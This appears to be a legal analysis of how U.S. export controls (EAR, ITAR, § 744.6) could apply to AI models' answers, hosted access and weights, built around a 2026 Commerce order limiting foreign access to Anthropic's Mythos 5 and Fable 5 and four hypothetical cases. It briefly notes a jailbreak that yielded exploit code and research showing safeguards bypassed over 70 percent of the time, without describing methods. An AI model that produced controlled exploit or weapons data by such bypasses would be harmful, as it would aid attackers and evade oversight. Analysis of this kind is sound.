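| A working exploit that meets the definition of intrusion software | Not listed |
| Unpublished technology for developing such exploits | ECCN 4E001.c, unless an exclusion applies |
| Software specially designed to generate, control or deliver exploits | ECCN 4D004 |

A working exploit is probably more useful to a criminal than an essay on how to write one, but the essay may be the only one of the two that needs a license. The two can also be hard to separate in practice, since well-commented exploit code may show how someone developed it.

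The narrow word "required" probably doesn't limit 4E001.c. The law firm Akin Gump's *New controls on cybersecurity items* adds the word in brackets to 4E001.a, which covers the technology behind the delivery tools. BIS's summary of 4E001.c doesn't contain it, and it would fit badly there because it refers to controlled performance or functions, and BIS doesn't control exploits. If "required" doesn't apply, the test for exploit-writing instructions is "necessary", and the entry is broader than the one for lathes. Commentators who quote "necessary" when discussing cyberattacks may be right about this entry, though not about the list in general.

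BIS also narrowed the control after security researchers objected. Its first proposal counted proprietary research on vulnerabilities and their exploitation as controlled technology (Federal Register, 2015). The proposal drew almost 300 comments, which raised substantial concerns about the effect on legitimate research and incident response (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). The Wassenaar countries renegotiated the text in 2017, and BIS brought their changes into U.S. law with an interim final rule in 2021.

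The main change was to exclude from 4E001 technology shared for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The technology must be shared in order to fix the problem, and the recipient must be responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix. A software developer, a network administrator or an organizer of a bug bounty program can qualify. Someone who only studies vulnerabilities does not, although other exclusions may apply if the researcher intends to publish.

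A chatbot provider often cannot tell whether the exclusion applies. Two users might paste in the same program and ask how an attacker could break it, one because they maintain the program and the other because they plan to attack the people who run it. The model may give both users the same answer, but 4E001.c would cover only the answer given to the second user.

When the entries apply, an exporter needs a license for every destination except Canada, unless an exception is available, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*. One exception, ACE, allows many exports to private customers. It generally doesn't cover government users in countries such as China and Russia, and an exporter can't use it if it has reason to know that the recipient will tamper with computer systems without the owner's permission.

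According to Anthropic, the June jailbreak produced exploit code and information about known flaws. Under BIS's own guidance, the information about flaws would not be on the control list, and neither would the code unless it came with enough explanation to count as development technology. The result would be different if Fable could build delivery tools, as the government's talk of a cyberweapon might suggest, but the government published no finding that it could.

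### The State Department's arms regulations

Some answers fall under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and related information and take precedence over the EAR. BIS warns, for example, that a military offensive exploit may be on the State Department's Munitions List even though Commerce's list leaves exploits out. The ITAR term for controlled information is "technical data", and according to Just Security, its definition also does not depend on whether a person or a machine produced the information.

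Just Security reports that the Law Reform Institute tested whether public AI models could produce such data. The testers worked with an expert who used to classify items for the State Department office that runs the ITAR. They asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about several categories of weapons, without trying to get around any safeguards. Every model gave information that would likely qualify as technical data in at least one category.

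These tests are fairly good evidence that models can give controlled answers, and later models are presumably more capable. The tests don't show how common such answers are, and nobody built anything from the answers to check whether they are correct. The institute kept the categories secret to avoid helping people evade the rules, so outsiders can't check its judgments. Because the tests used the Munitions List, they are only indirect evidence about the items on Commerce's list.

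The ITAR are stricter than the EAR in at least two ways. They exclude public information only if it is available through particular channels, such as bookstores and libraries, so information from an ordinary website might be subject to the ITAR but not the EAR. The State Department also regulates "defense services" under the ITAR, whereas BIS says in its cyber guidance that the EAR don't control services. A company whose model helps a foreign engineer troubleshoot a missile design might therefore violate the ITAR even if no single answer contained technical data, though this would be a new application of the rules.

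When Just Security's analysis appeared, neither agency had given authoritative guidance on AI outputs, and neither appears to have done so since. Lutnick's June 12 letter named two models but did not identify any category of output. BIS's November 19 rule was mainly about chips.

### An exporter who hasn't read the export

An exporter of technical drawings can normally ask a lawyer to classify them before sending them. An AI company doesn't know what its model will answer until the model answers, and usually nobody at the company reads the answer even then. Just Security estimates that a proper classification takes an expert hours, but the company would have to classify millions of different texts a day, each within seconds.

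It is unclear whether the company is the exporter. BIS defines the exporter as the person in the United States with authority "to determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". The foreign user chooses the question but is the recipient and is outside the United States, and the model isn't a person. That leaves the company, which decides who gets access and which safeguards to use. Just Security considers this the most defensible reading when one company both develops and runs a closed model. If another American firm builds its own product on the model and chooses the customers, that firm may fit the definition better. An American user who receives a controlled answer and emails it abroad is an exporter in the usual way.

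Civil liability for unlicensed exports is strict, so BIS can penalize a company that didn't know what it was sending. Just Security infers that a user's jailbreak would not automatically excuse the company. Knowledge does matter for many catch-all controls and some license exceptions, and BIS defines it to include "awareness of a high probability" that something is the case. BIS can infer that awareness from willful avoidance of the facts, so a company would gain little by deleting its logs.

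This definition is awkward to apply to a service with a huge number of users, because the company can be almost certain that it is exporting controlled technology while having no reason to suspect any particular answer. Suppose, for illustration, that one answer in ten million contains technology that needs a license, and that the model gives ten million answers a day. If the answers are independent, the chance of at least one controlled answer in a day is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^10,000,000, or about 63 percent. Over a week it exceeds 99.9 percent.

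The more sensible reading is that the company "knows" of a violation only if some sign points to a particular user or exchange, such as repeated alerts from the company's own filters. BIS could instead say that the company knows because violations are highly probable and it has chosen to carry on, but on that reading a large email provider also knows that some of its customers are sending controlled drawings abroad. No court appears to have decided this question for AI. Civil liability is strict, so the company is exposed to it whether or not it "knows".

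Filters and user screening would reduce violations but would not give the company a safe harbor. BIS would probably consider a serious effort when setting a penalty, but a controlled answer that gets through a good filter is still an export. Just Security cites research in which professional testers got past AI safeguards more than 70 percent of the time. Besides assessing the danger of an answer, a filter would have to check performance thresholds and whether anyone had already published the information.

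The company has to establish each user's nationality as well as location. In Just Security's examples, a transfer to a Canadian in Canada may need no license, the same transfer to a South African in the United States may be a deemed export, and a transfer to a Russian in Russia may be forbidden. Users can hide their location and lie about their identity. Even with perfect identity checks, the company would still have to classify its answers to users whose nationality or location could restrict the transfer.

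If the company blocked every question close to a controlled subject, the model would be of little use to ordinary engineers, because the two sets of regulations cover aerospace, advanced manufacturing, electronics and many other fields. Some of those engineers would presumably switch to Chinese models, whose makers don't face comparable restrictions. The EAR let BIS relax a control when foreign suppliers offer something comparable, but BIS does this item by item, and a general-purpose model involves hundreds of entries at once.

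Just Security recommends that the agencies set stricter expectations for the most sensitive technologies and more flexible ones elsewhere, and accept that no filter will be perfect. That seems right as policy, but it also implies that companies can't fully comply with the present rules if the output theory is correct.

### A preventive ban

The government can use the same difficulties to argue for closing the model to foreigners. If some answers would be unlawful exports and the company can't reliably block them, the only sure way to prevent them is to stop serving foreigners until the safeguards work. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would need a "prophylactic" justification like this to defend an order as broad as the one Anthropic described.

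The argument fits the way export control normally works. An exporter has to get a license before sending an item, because nobody can take information back afterward. BIS has also required a license because of what might come up in conversation. A 2022 BIS FAQ describes a security professional who plans to train a business partner's staff in a country such as China and learns that government officials and their consultants will attend. BIS said the trainer needed a license, because controlled information might reach the officials. Like an AI company, the trainer couldn't know every question in advance.

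The training example is much narrower than the Anthropic order, though. The trainer intended to teach a subject that the list covers and knew that particular recipients were a problem. BIS still let the partner's security staff attend under the license exception. The Anthropic order covered every foreigner and every subject, so it stopped the Canadian shop owner in Case B from repairing a web page because someone else might ask about exploits.

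The argument from a failed safeguard would also apply to other models. The Law Reform Institute got likely controlled information from all four developers' models without a jailbreak. If some leakage is enough to close a model to foreigners, the government should have closed all of them, but according to Rozenshtein it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. To justify singling out Fable and Mythos, it would have to show that their answers were considerably more harmful or their safeguards considerably weaker, which the two sides disputed.

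Harvard Law Review objects that the June 12 letter targeted the models themselves, without mentioning individual outputs or saying which controlled items they would help someone develop. It adds that future answers are at most "potential access" to technology, which BIS has said is not a release. The second objection seems weaker to me, since every license requirement applies to exports that haven't happened yet. I think a court would find the first stronger, because a license requirement has to describe the exports it covers, and "anything the model says to a foreigner" does not describe controlled technology.

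If the output theory is correct, companies already needed licenses for listed technology in their models' answers before June 12, with or without a letter. For those companies' foreign users, the letter mainly added a license requirement for all the other answers. The output theory can't by itself authorize that requirement, so the government would need either a catch-all control that covers the unlisted answers or a theory on which access to the model is itself the export.

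### What precedent there is

HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the June order as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. There seems to be no public case in which Commerce or the State Department penalized a company for an answer its model generated.

Precedent for controlling the same information when people share it with each other is much stronger. According to a Lawfare essay on testing AI models for biological risks, the rules already hinder this testing because sharing some biological information with a foreign expert in a San Francisco office can be a restricted export. BIS's cyber guidance takes a similar approach to online services. It says hacking is generally outside the EAR, except to the extent that someone also exports controlled hardware, software or technical data. By the same reasoning, an AI company could provide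 an uncontrolled service and still export a controlled answer through it.

The theory has a firm basis in the text of the regulations, but nobody has tested it on an AI model that generates the information on request.

### Results in the four cases

In **Case A**, the foreign engineer may use the model at work as well as open the weights file, but this theory covers only the use. If the model answers with controlled technology or source code, the laboratory has made a deemed export to the engineer's country. This could happen more easily than with a public product, because internal models may be more capable and have fewer safeguards. Just Security suggests that laboratories adopt the "technology control plans" that universities and defense contractors use, with staff screening, training and logs of what people ask the model. Unlike with members of the public, the laboratory knows the engineer's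 nationality and, as the employer, can set rules.

**Case B**, the shop owner's web page, needs no license. The repaired code is software, so the company may technically have exported an unlisted item to Canada, but that has no practical consequence.

The theory is strongest in Case C. If the design information is unpublished and is "required" for a machine tool that meets the 2B001 thresholds, the reply is controlled technology and the provider is probably the exporter. Whether the provider needed a license depends on where the user is. The provider could face a civil penalty even if it did not notice.

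In **Case D**, the result depends on the request. A tool for delivering exploits would fall under 4D004, and the provider would need a license or an exception to send it to the reseller. The reseller would have to consider the same rules before passing it on to the Chinese military-intelligence body. An exploit on its own is unlisted software, so the provider would normally need a license only under a catch-all control. Whether one applies may depend on what the provider knew about the reseller's customer. A routine translation usually contains no controlled technology, even if it is useful to an intelligence service.

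## The theory that a U.S. company may not support forbidden end uses

Suppose the Chinese military-intelligence body in Case D asks the model only to translate newspaper articles. The translations don't contain the model's weights and are rarely technology, so the provider hasn't exported a controlled item under the weights theory or the output theory. It may still need a license under the support theory, which depends on whom the provider is helping.

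The best argument for this theory is an analogy with a consultant. An American engineer flies abroad and spends a month advising a foreign missile program, using only information from public textbooks. The engineer may have exported nothing that the EAR control but has still helped the program, and for some countries U.S. law forbids this help without a license. A hosted model resembles the engineer more than it resembles a shipped machine, because the customer describes a problem and gets help with it while the model stays with the provider. A lawyer who relies on the support theory therefore doesn't have to settle whether the session was an export.

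BIS says in its cyber guidance that the EAR don't control services, which is generally right. The main exception is in Part 744, which contains BIS's controls on end uses and end users. Most of Part 744 applies only when someone exports an item, but § 744.6 also covers what U.S. persons do when they export nothing.

### Catch-all controls on items

The oldest catch-all controls, in §§ 744.2 to 744.4, cover nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological weapons uses. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University dates them to the early 1990s. They deal with widely available goods that can still help someone build a weapon. For example, an ordinary pump needs a license if the exporter knows it is going to a chemical weapons plant. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean 2025) explains that these controls also cover unlisted items of U.S. origin, so they still apply to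 the closed model weights that BIS took off its list in November 2026.

Section 744.22, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, does the same for military intelligence. An exporter needs a license for any item subject to the EAR if it knows the item is intended, even in part, for a "military-intelligence end use" or "military-intelligence end user". The rule covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus two groups of embargoed and terrorism-listed countries. Within those groups, BIS names agencies in Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

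A military-intelligence end use must involve military items, such as those on the State Department's Munitions List, that support the work of a military-intelligence agency. Building or repairing a reconnaissance drone for the agency would qualify. A military-intelligence end user is any intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed services or national guard, and an export to one needs a license whatever the item is for. BIS's examples include Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. Other organizations in the listed countries can also qualify, but elsewhere only those that BIS names do.

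This section mostly does not cover civilian intelligence agencies. China's Ministry of State Security isn't part of the armed services, so BIS refers exporters to § 744.21, *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*. For China, that rule covers only items on a supplementary list, which leaves out most ordinary software.

For a hosted model, all of these controls have the same gap, because they apply only if the provider exports an item. If the model writes a spreadsheet macro for the Intelligence Bureau, the macro is software, so the provider has exported an item and needs a license if it knows who the customer is. But if the model summarizes a newspaper article for the same customer, the provider probably hasn't exported an item. Even if the customer finds the summary more useful than the macro, these sections don't cover it unless access to the model itself is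 an export. Lutnick's June 12 letter reportedly cited § 744.22, so the government would still have had to show an export.

### What counts as support

Section 744.6 closes that gap for U.S. persons. As of August 2026, in eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, no U.S. person could "support" any of the following without a license:

| Forbidden end use or end user | Where |
|---|---|
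| Nuclear explosive devices | Any country that BIS has not exempted by name |
| Missiles | Countries of missile-proliferation concern, and Cuba |
| Chemical or biological weapons | Anywhere |
| Whole plants for making certain chemical weapons precursors | Anywhere outside the Australia Group, whose members coordinate controls on such chemicals |
| Military-intelligence end uses and end users | The same countries as in § 744.22 |

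The definition of support has four parts. Three concern items not subject to the EAR: shipping them from one foreign country to another, transferring them within a country, and facilitating either. The fourth is performing "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" one of the forbidden end uses or end users. BIS's examples include storing, financing and servicing goods.

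An AI company that answers prompts for a paying customer is plausibly performing both a contract and a service. The definition of support has no minimum amount of help, so either a translation or an exploit can qualify. The amount matters when the company applies for a license involving the four weapons categories, because BIS denies the application if the support would make a "material contribution". For military intelligence, BIS presumes denial whether or not the contribution would be material.

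Section 744.6 can apply even when the model is open. BIS excludes published software and information from the chip-factory controls added to this section in 2022, but it has written no such exclusion for the prohibitions in the table. CSET also concludes that the controls on U.S. persons apply to help that uses open-source software. An American company that hosts a freely downloadable model for the GRU could therefore violate § 744.6, even though the GRU could have downloaded the weights and run the model itself.

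A U.S. company's foreign branches count as U.S. persons. A separately incorporated Irish subsidiary does not, but its American employees do. According to CSET, § 744.6 also affects foreigners abroad who act on behalf of a U.S. person. Where another agency already requires a license, as the State Department does for defense services, that agency's rules apply instead of § 744.6.

The phrase "you know may" is the hardest part of the definition to interpret. In the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, but here the provider needs to know only of a possibility. On a literal reading, a company with hundreds of millions of users would always meet this test, because it knows that its service may benefit someone in Chinese military intelligence. The more sensible reading, as with the output theory, is that the provider must know something about a particular customer or arrangement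 that makes help to a forbidden user a real possibility. Once it knows that a reseller's client is the Intelligence Bureau, the government does not have to prove what the Bureau did with each answer, because the definition requires only that the service "may" help.

### The limits that Congress set

ECRA lets Commerce regulate exports of items generally. But according to FedLexGraph's *Export Control Reform*, a copy of the statute, Commerce can regulate the activities of U.S. persons only if they relate to something "specific" on a closed list. The first five entries are nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, complete factories for chemical weapons ingredients, and other countries' nuclear projects at sea. The sixth is "foreign military, security, or intelligence services".

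Cyberattacks are not on the list. If a criminal gang abroad uses an American model to write ransomware, the provider's help doesn't relate to any of the six subjects unless the gang works for one of the listed services. The theory therefore covers only part of the hacking risk that Commerce and Anthropic argued about in June 2026. Advanced AI isn't on the list either, so BIS could use this power to control support for it only by connecting the AI to a listed weapon or service.

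The last entry originally covered only "foreign military intelligence services", as Justia's *Authority of the President* (2018) shows. BIS cited that entry, along with ECRA's general permission to take other necessary actions, in January 2021, when its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) added military intelligence to § 744.6.

In December 2022, Congress widened the entry through section 5589(b) of that year's defense authorization act, which lets BIS control support by U.S. persons for ordinary armies, police forces and civilian intelligence agencies. In July 2024, BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed using part of this power to extend § 744.6 to military end users, intelligence end users and a new category of military-production activities. It also proposed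 clarifying the definition of support.

BIS had not adopted the proposal by August 13, 2026, when the government's online text of § 744.6 still covered only military intelligence. So an AI company violates § 744.6 by knowingly serving the Intelligence Bureau, but probably not by knowingly serving China's Ministry of State Security. That difference is hard to defend as policy, and BIS could remove it by rule, without new legislation.

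### American help for Chinese chip factories

BIS has taken its power over U.S. persons furthest in semiconductors. Besides the direct prohibitions, § 744.6 lets BIS tell U.S. persons that an activity needs a license because it "could involve" forbidden support. In October 2022, BIS used this provision to restrict American help to factories in China that make advanced chips. It reasoned that such chips go into supercomputers, which can help design weapons. An American technician who repaired an etching machine in a Chinese factory could need a license, even if the machine was entirely foreign and nobody had shown that the factory's chips would end up in a weapons laboratory.

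This precedent is useful for the support theory because BIS regulated an ordinary commercial service based on what it might lead to several steps later. CSET thinks § 744.6 could serve as a structure for AI controls, but says it is debatable whether chip production belongs under the same authority as nuclear and biological weapons. The more steps there are between a regulated service and a weapon, the less the word "specific" in ECRA limits BIS's authority.

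BIS did define the restricted activities closely, though. The chip controls cover people who authorize shipments of certain items, deliver them, or service them. Whether the controls apply depends on the kind of chips the factory makes or the kind of equipment involved, and on where the factory's parent company is headquartered. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the controls to focus them better and avoid "unintended impacts", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The current text exempts clerical work and individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, as long as no Chinese company owns a majority of their employer.

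BIS could copy this design for AI. For example, it could require a license to serve models above a stated level of hacking ability to companies headquartered in China, on the ground that the service could involve support for military intelligence. Such a rule would be open to challenge, but it would apply to an identifiable class of customers and state its connection to an end user named in ECRA.

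### The 2025 statement on training AI models

BIS applied § 744.6 to AI explicitly on May 13, 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. In a policy statement, BIS (2025) listed three activities that may need a license:

1. Exporting advanced chips to a company such as a foreign cloud provider, knowing that it will use them to train AI models for parties headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau.
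2. Transferring chips that such a company already has, knowing that the recipient will use them for the same kind of training.
3. Providing support or any other service as a U.S. person, knowing that it will be used for, or may assist, that training.

In all three cases, the license requirement arises only when there is also knowledge that the resulting model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or for a military-intelligence end use or end user. If an American cloud company rents chips to a Shanghai retailer that is training a shopping assistant, the statement gives no reason to think that a license is necessary. It does give a reason if the company learns that the retailer is training the model for the Intelligence Bureau.

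The third activity matters most for the support theory. BIS had long held that providing computing power over the internet isn't subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Section 744.6 applies even without an export, so BIS could warn the same cloud companies without first reversing that position. BIS's November 2026 rule on data centers instead regulates exports of the chips.

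Some summaries make the policy statement sound broader than it is. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS warned about the use of American chips for "training and inference of Chinese AI models". The policy statement covers only training, which BIS defines in a footnote as feeding a model large quantities of data while algorithms evaluate and improve its performance. It does not cover inference, which means running a finished model to get answers. Even a warning about inference on Chinese models would concern a customer that runs its own model on rented chips, not one that asks an American company's model a question.

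A customer that pays for training can end up with a weights file that it can keep using after the contract ends, while a chat customer keeps only the answers. The training customer also has to negotiate for thousands of chips over weeks or months, which gives the cloud company a chance to find out who it is. A chat provider may know only a customer's email address and payment card.

Fine-tuning and distillation fall in between. In fine-tuning, a customer uploads data and the provider trains a copy of its model on it. This fits BIS's definition of training if the quantity of data is large, even when the provider keeps the weights. In distillation, a customer collects many of a model's answers and trains its own model on them. The provider is only answering prompts, but its answers "may assist" the training, which is the wording of the third activity. A provider that knew a Chinese company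 was distilling its model for the Intelligence Bureau would have trouble arguing that the statement didn't apply.

An AI company could argue that the rule doesn't cover answering ordinary prompts, because BIS left that off its list of activities of concern. The argument is weak, because BIS was interpreting a regulation that already covers "any" service, and a policy statement about one kind of service doesn't exempt the others. But the omission leaves AI companies without BIS guidance on how to apply § 744.6 to a chat service.

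### AI-assisted weapons work

Before BIS's 2024 proposal, CSET argued that the government may not need new powers to deal with the most alarming uses of AI. It noted that people debating export controls usually focus on lists of items or companies and overlook the catch-all controls. If an American used an AI model to develop a new biological weapon anywhere in the world, § 744.6 would already forbid it, whichever country the model came from. If a foreign company planned to send an American model to a missile program, BIS could notify the company that it needed a license, which BIS would probably refuse.

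Both examples are persuasive, but neither involves a company that only hosts a model. In the weapons example, the violator is the person using the model, who knows what it is being used for. In the missile example, someone transfers the model itself. It is harder to say what the law requires of a U.S. provider when an unknown user abroad asks its model for help with a pathogen.

The provider's duty is clearest once it knows about the forbidden end use. If its safety staff read the exchange, conclude that the user is working on a biological weapon, and leave the account open, the provider is performing a service that it knows may assist that end use. The user's location doesn't matter much, because this prohibition applies worldwide. It also doesn't matter whether the answers met the output theory's tests for controlled technology.

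CSET acknowledges that the rules don't cover AI work unless the person doing it knows of a weapons use or BIS has given notice. They also don't cover foreigners abroad who use foreign-made items outside U.S. jurisdiction. The catch-all controls are therefore better suited to punishing deliberate help and cutting off known users than to preventing misuse by unidentified people.

### Anonymous users and resellers

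Knowledge is part of the definition of support. A provider that reasonably did not know it was serving the GRU has not violated § 744.6, although it might violate a list-based control by unknowingly sending out a controlled design. Refusing to look does not protect a provider here either. BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, as CSET describes it, requires a company to resolve any warning sign before proceeding.

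BIS wrote most of its warning signs for physical goods and data centers. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Advanced Computing Integrated* reports that the due-diligence steps in BIS's May 2025 guidance include additional review of data centers above 10 megawatts, which does not help a model provider assess a chat account. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) reports that a customer's unwillingness to answer questions may be a red flag, and this sign is easier to apply to AI models. By analogy, a model provider should probably worry about a reseller that won't say who its customers are, a group of accounts that share one payment method and hide their location, or prompts that contain a military unit's internal documents.

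A single warning sign is seldom enough to show a high probability. Suppose that one account in a million belongs to a military-intelligence body, and that a warning sign appears on 90 percent of those accounts and 0.1 percent of all others. On a service with ten million accounts, ten would belong to military-intelligence bodies. The sign would appear on nine of them and on about 10,000 other accounts, so a flagged account would have about a 0.09 percent chance of belonging to a military-intelligence body. A second, independent sign with the same rates would raise the chance to about 45 percent, and a third would raise it above 99 percent.

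It is hard to say that a provider in this position "knows" anything about a customer with one flag, but it can still ask 10,000 customers for more information. Ignoring an account with two or three flags would be risky. In practice, flags are rarely independent, since someone who hides their location for innocent reasons may also use an unusual payment method, so the probability would rise more slowly with each flag than in the example.

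Automated monitoring makes it harder to say what the company knows. A filter may flag an account thousands of times before an employee reviews it. BIS would presumably argue that a company is aware of what its own system reports, especially if it chose not to have anyone read the reports. The company could answer that a filter that often raises false alarms gives it grounds for suspicion, not awareness. BIS doesn't appear to have addressed the question for AI services.

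The government can apply this theory more easily to resellers than to individual users, because the provider signs a contract with each reseller and can require it to identify its customers, keep records and refuse certain business. If the reseller is a foreign company working abroad, § 744.6 generally doesn't bind it, so the American provider may be the only party that BIS can hold responsible under that section. A January 2026 BIS rule on chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026) includes a similar condition that the recipient screen its customers to keep parties prohibited under Part 744 from using the chips remotely.

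### Why the theory can't justify a ban on all foreigners

The June 12 letter covered every foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. To defend a ban that broad under the support theory, the government would have to argue that any foreign account might be a front for a military-intelligence agency. Under that argument, the provider can't tell which accounts are fronts, so serving any of them "could involve" forbidden support.

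This argument has some merit. BIS does not have to prove knowledge when it gives notice of a license requirement under § 744.6, and the chip-factory controls show that it is willing to restrict a whole class of activities without evidence about each factory. An intelligence agency that wanted access to a restricted model would also probably use a front company in a friendly country.

But the same agency could use a front company in Delaware or an American's stolen account. Support depends on who benefits, and a foreign passport is poor evidence of that. A ban on foreigners stops the Canadian shop owner and the laboratory's own engineer, whose identities are easy to check, but does not stop anyone using an account that appears to be American. If the mere possibility of a hidden user were enough to require a license, BIS could also require one for every email service and online course, and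 the word "specific" in ECRA would have no effect.

The theory would support a narrower order. BIS could require a license to serve named agencies, companies working for them, or resellers that refuse to identify their customers. It could also cover all companies headquartered in China, as it did for chips, but it would then have to explain how serving a Chinese hotel chain, for example, could help military intelligence.

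### What the theory means for the four cases

The foreign engineer in **Case A** doesn't need a license just to open the weights file, because working at an American laboratory isn't a forbidden end use. The engineer is a foreign person under the deemed export rules but also a U.S. person under § 744.6, because that section includes anyone located in the United States. An engineer who used the model in California to help a military-intelligence agency in their home country would therefore be personally liable, and so would the laboratory if it knew and allowed it.

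**Case B** needs no license. Repairing a Canadian shop's web page doesn't assist any of the end uses or end users in § 744.6.

In **Case C**, the result depends on what the user wants the machine tool for. A design that makes a lathe precise only to 3 micrometers is outside the control list under the output theory, but helping with it is forbidden support if the provider knows that the lathe will make parts for nuclear weapons in a country that BIS hasn't exempted. If the lathe is for a car factory, helping with even a design precise enough for the control list isn't forbidden support, though the design may still be controlled under the output theory.

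The theory fits **Case D** best. If the provider knows that the reseller's customer is a military-intelligence body in China, it needs a license for all of the work, including the routine translation, and should expect BIS to refuse. If it has no sign of who the customer is, it hasn't violated § 744.6. Most real reseller cases probably fall between these two, and the provider's liability would then depend on which warning signs it had and what it did about them.

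## The theory that the model as a whole is controlled

The Canadian shop owner in Case B receives no weights, no controlled technology and no help with a weapon, so none of the theories so far requires a license for an AI model to repair the shop's web page. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June 12, 2026 letter to Anthropic did require one, at least as Anthropic read it. To defend that requirement, the government needs the whole-model theory, under which the model itself is the controlled item and giving a foreign person access to it is an export. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) says Lutnick applied laws about transfers of sensitive technology to the "mere usage" of AI models.

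### The government's best case

A foreign intelligence service that wants to break into a power company needs the ability to find software flaws and turn them into working attacks. It can get that ability by using the running model, even if the weights never leave California. No single answer contains the ability, because an attack may take hundreds of exchanges in which the model reads code, tries something, fails and tries again. A lawyer who checked each exchange against the control list might find nothing controlled. If the government controls only files and individual answers, it leaves out the ability to carry out attacks, which is what it is worried about.

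Parts of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) support this view. The purposes of export controls include keeping items out of activities meant to cause "significant interference with or disruption of critical infrastructure" (U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*, 2021). The President must also apply the controls "without regard to the nature of the underlying transaction", so a monthly subscription isn't automatically exempt. ECRA's definitions of "export" and "technology" both use the word "includes", which leaves room for cases that Congress didn't list. Section 4817, which FindLaw reproduces, covers emerging technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States" and lets Commerce impose interim controls on them by informing one person that an export needs a license.

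The government may also have to act quickly. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, an interview for the newsletter ChinaTalk, contrasts an AI model with a fighter jet, whose range and speed officials know years before they decide who may buy it. Even a thousand testers can miss what a model will do once the public has it. If someone then finds a way around the safeguards, foreign users have access to the dangerous abilities until the government acts. The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, finds this argument persuasive and describes the order as the conservative move, which is to stop the deemed export first and judge the technical merits later.

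These are good reasons for the government to have an emergency power over AI models, but they don't show that Congress put that power in ECRA. The law also sets limits. Under the same statement of policy, the government should use export controls "only to the extent necessary" and after considering the effect on the economy. Congress added that unilateral controls generally work less well on items that are widely available from foreign sources. Anthropic's finding that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities is therefore relevant to the law as well as to the technical dispute, although it covered only the Amazon technique, not everything Fable can do.

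The argument from failed safeguards also has no obvious limit. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that all AI models will have vulnerabilities that need patching. The government could therefore use the same argument against any capable model. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told Schneider that an administration with this approach could hardly permit an open model as capable as Mythos. But the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) generally do not cover published software and technology. Once a developer had released such a model's weights to everyone, the whole-model theory would no longer cover it, even though the danger would be greater.

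### What Lutnick wrote on June 12

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. According to Harvard Law Review, Lutnick imposed the license requirement on "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". He identified the models by product name, whereas the repealed entry for model weights had used a technical threshold. Other developers therefore had no threshold to check their own models against, and it was unclear whether the requirement would cover a retrained version under a new name.

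The letter also left open what a "model" is. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. If Lutnick meant the weights, he named the same item twice. The two names make more sense if he meant two services, but then the list of restricted acts fits badly. *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, from Cyber Security News, reports four acts that needed a license:

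- sending or taking the model out of the United States in any manner;
- sending or taking it from one foreign country to another;
- transferring it within a foreign country;
- releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States, including an Anthropic employee.

Anthropic also needed a license for "deemed reexports", such as releasing technology in a London office to an engineer from India. All of these terms come from the ordinary definitions in the EAR. They describe what someone might do with a weights file on a drive, and none mentions prompting or using a model. The letter restricts hosted access only if access counts as sending or releasing the model, which is a separate dispute.

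Lutnick cited two authorities: § 744.22(b) of the EAR, on military intelligence, and § 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, on emerging technologies. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members asked him to identify every other authority he relied on.

Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" through the online portal of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and the requirement would last until BIS replaced the letter with another. This procedure suits a manufacturer with a few foreign customers, but Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

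### What changed on June 26

In his second letter, Lutnick used the word "access", which doesn't appear in the reported operative text of the first. He had found the safeguards good enough "to permit certain trusted partners to access the Claude Mythos 5 Model", as quoted by Semafor. He then returned to the language of the EAR, writing that Anthropic no longer needed a license "to export, reexport, or in-country transfer" Mythos 5 to the entities in Annex A, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own. Together, the two passages are the clearest evidence that Commerce regarded access as an export.

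Annex A listed U.S. institutions, which is odd for an export license. An American company isn't a foreign person, so Anthropic had never needed a license to give it the model inside the United States. The exemption mattered for the institutions' foreign staff and any offices abroad, and it let Anthropic serve each institution without separating foreign users from American ones. In practice, the annex became a list of who could use Mythos in the United States.

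Lutnick also eased the restrictions on Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, and kept them on Fable, the version with more. According to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, the other requirements were to "remain in effect until further notice". This difference in treatment makes sense if Commerce was regulating who could use each service, since Mythos went to vetted institutions and Fable to the general public. It would be hard to explain if the controlled item were the weights, which the two versions share.

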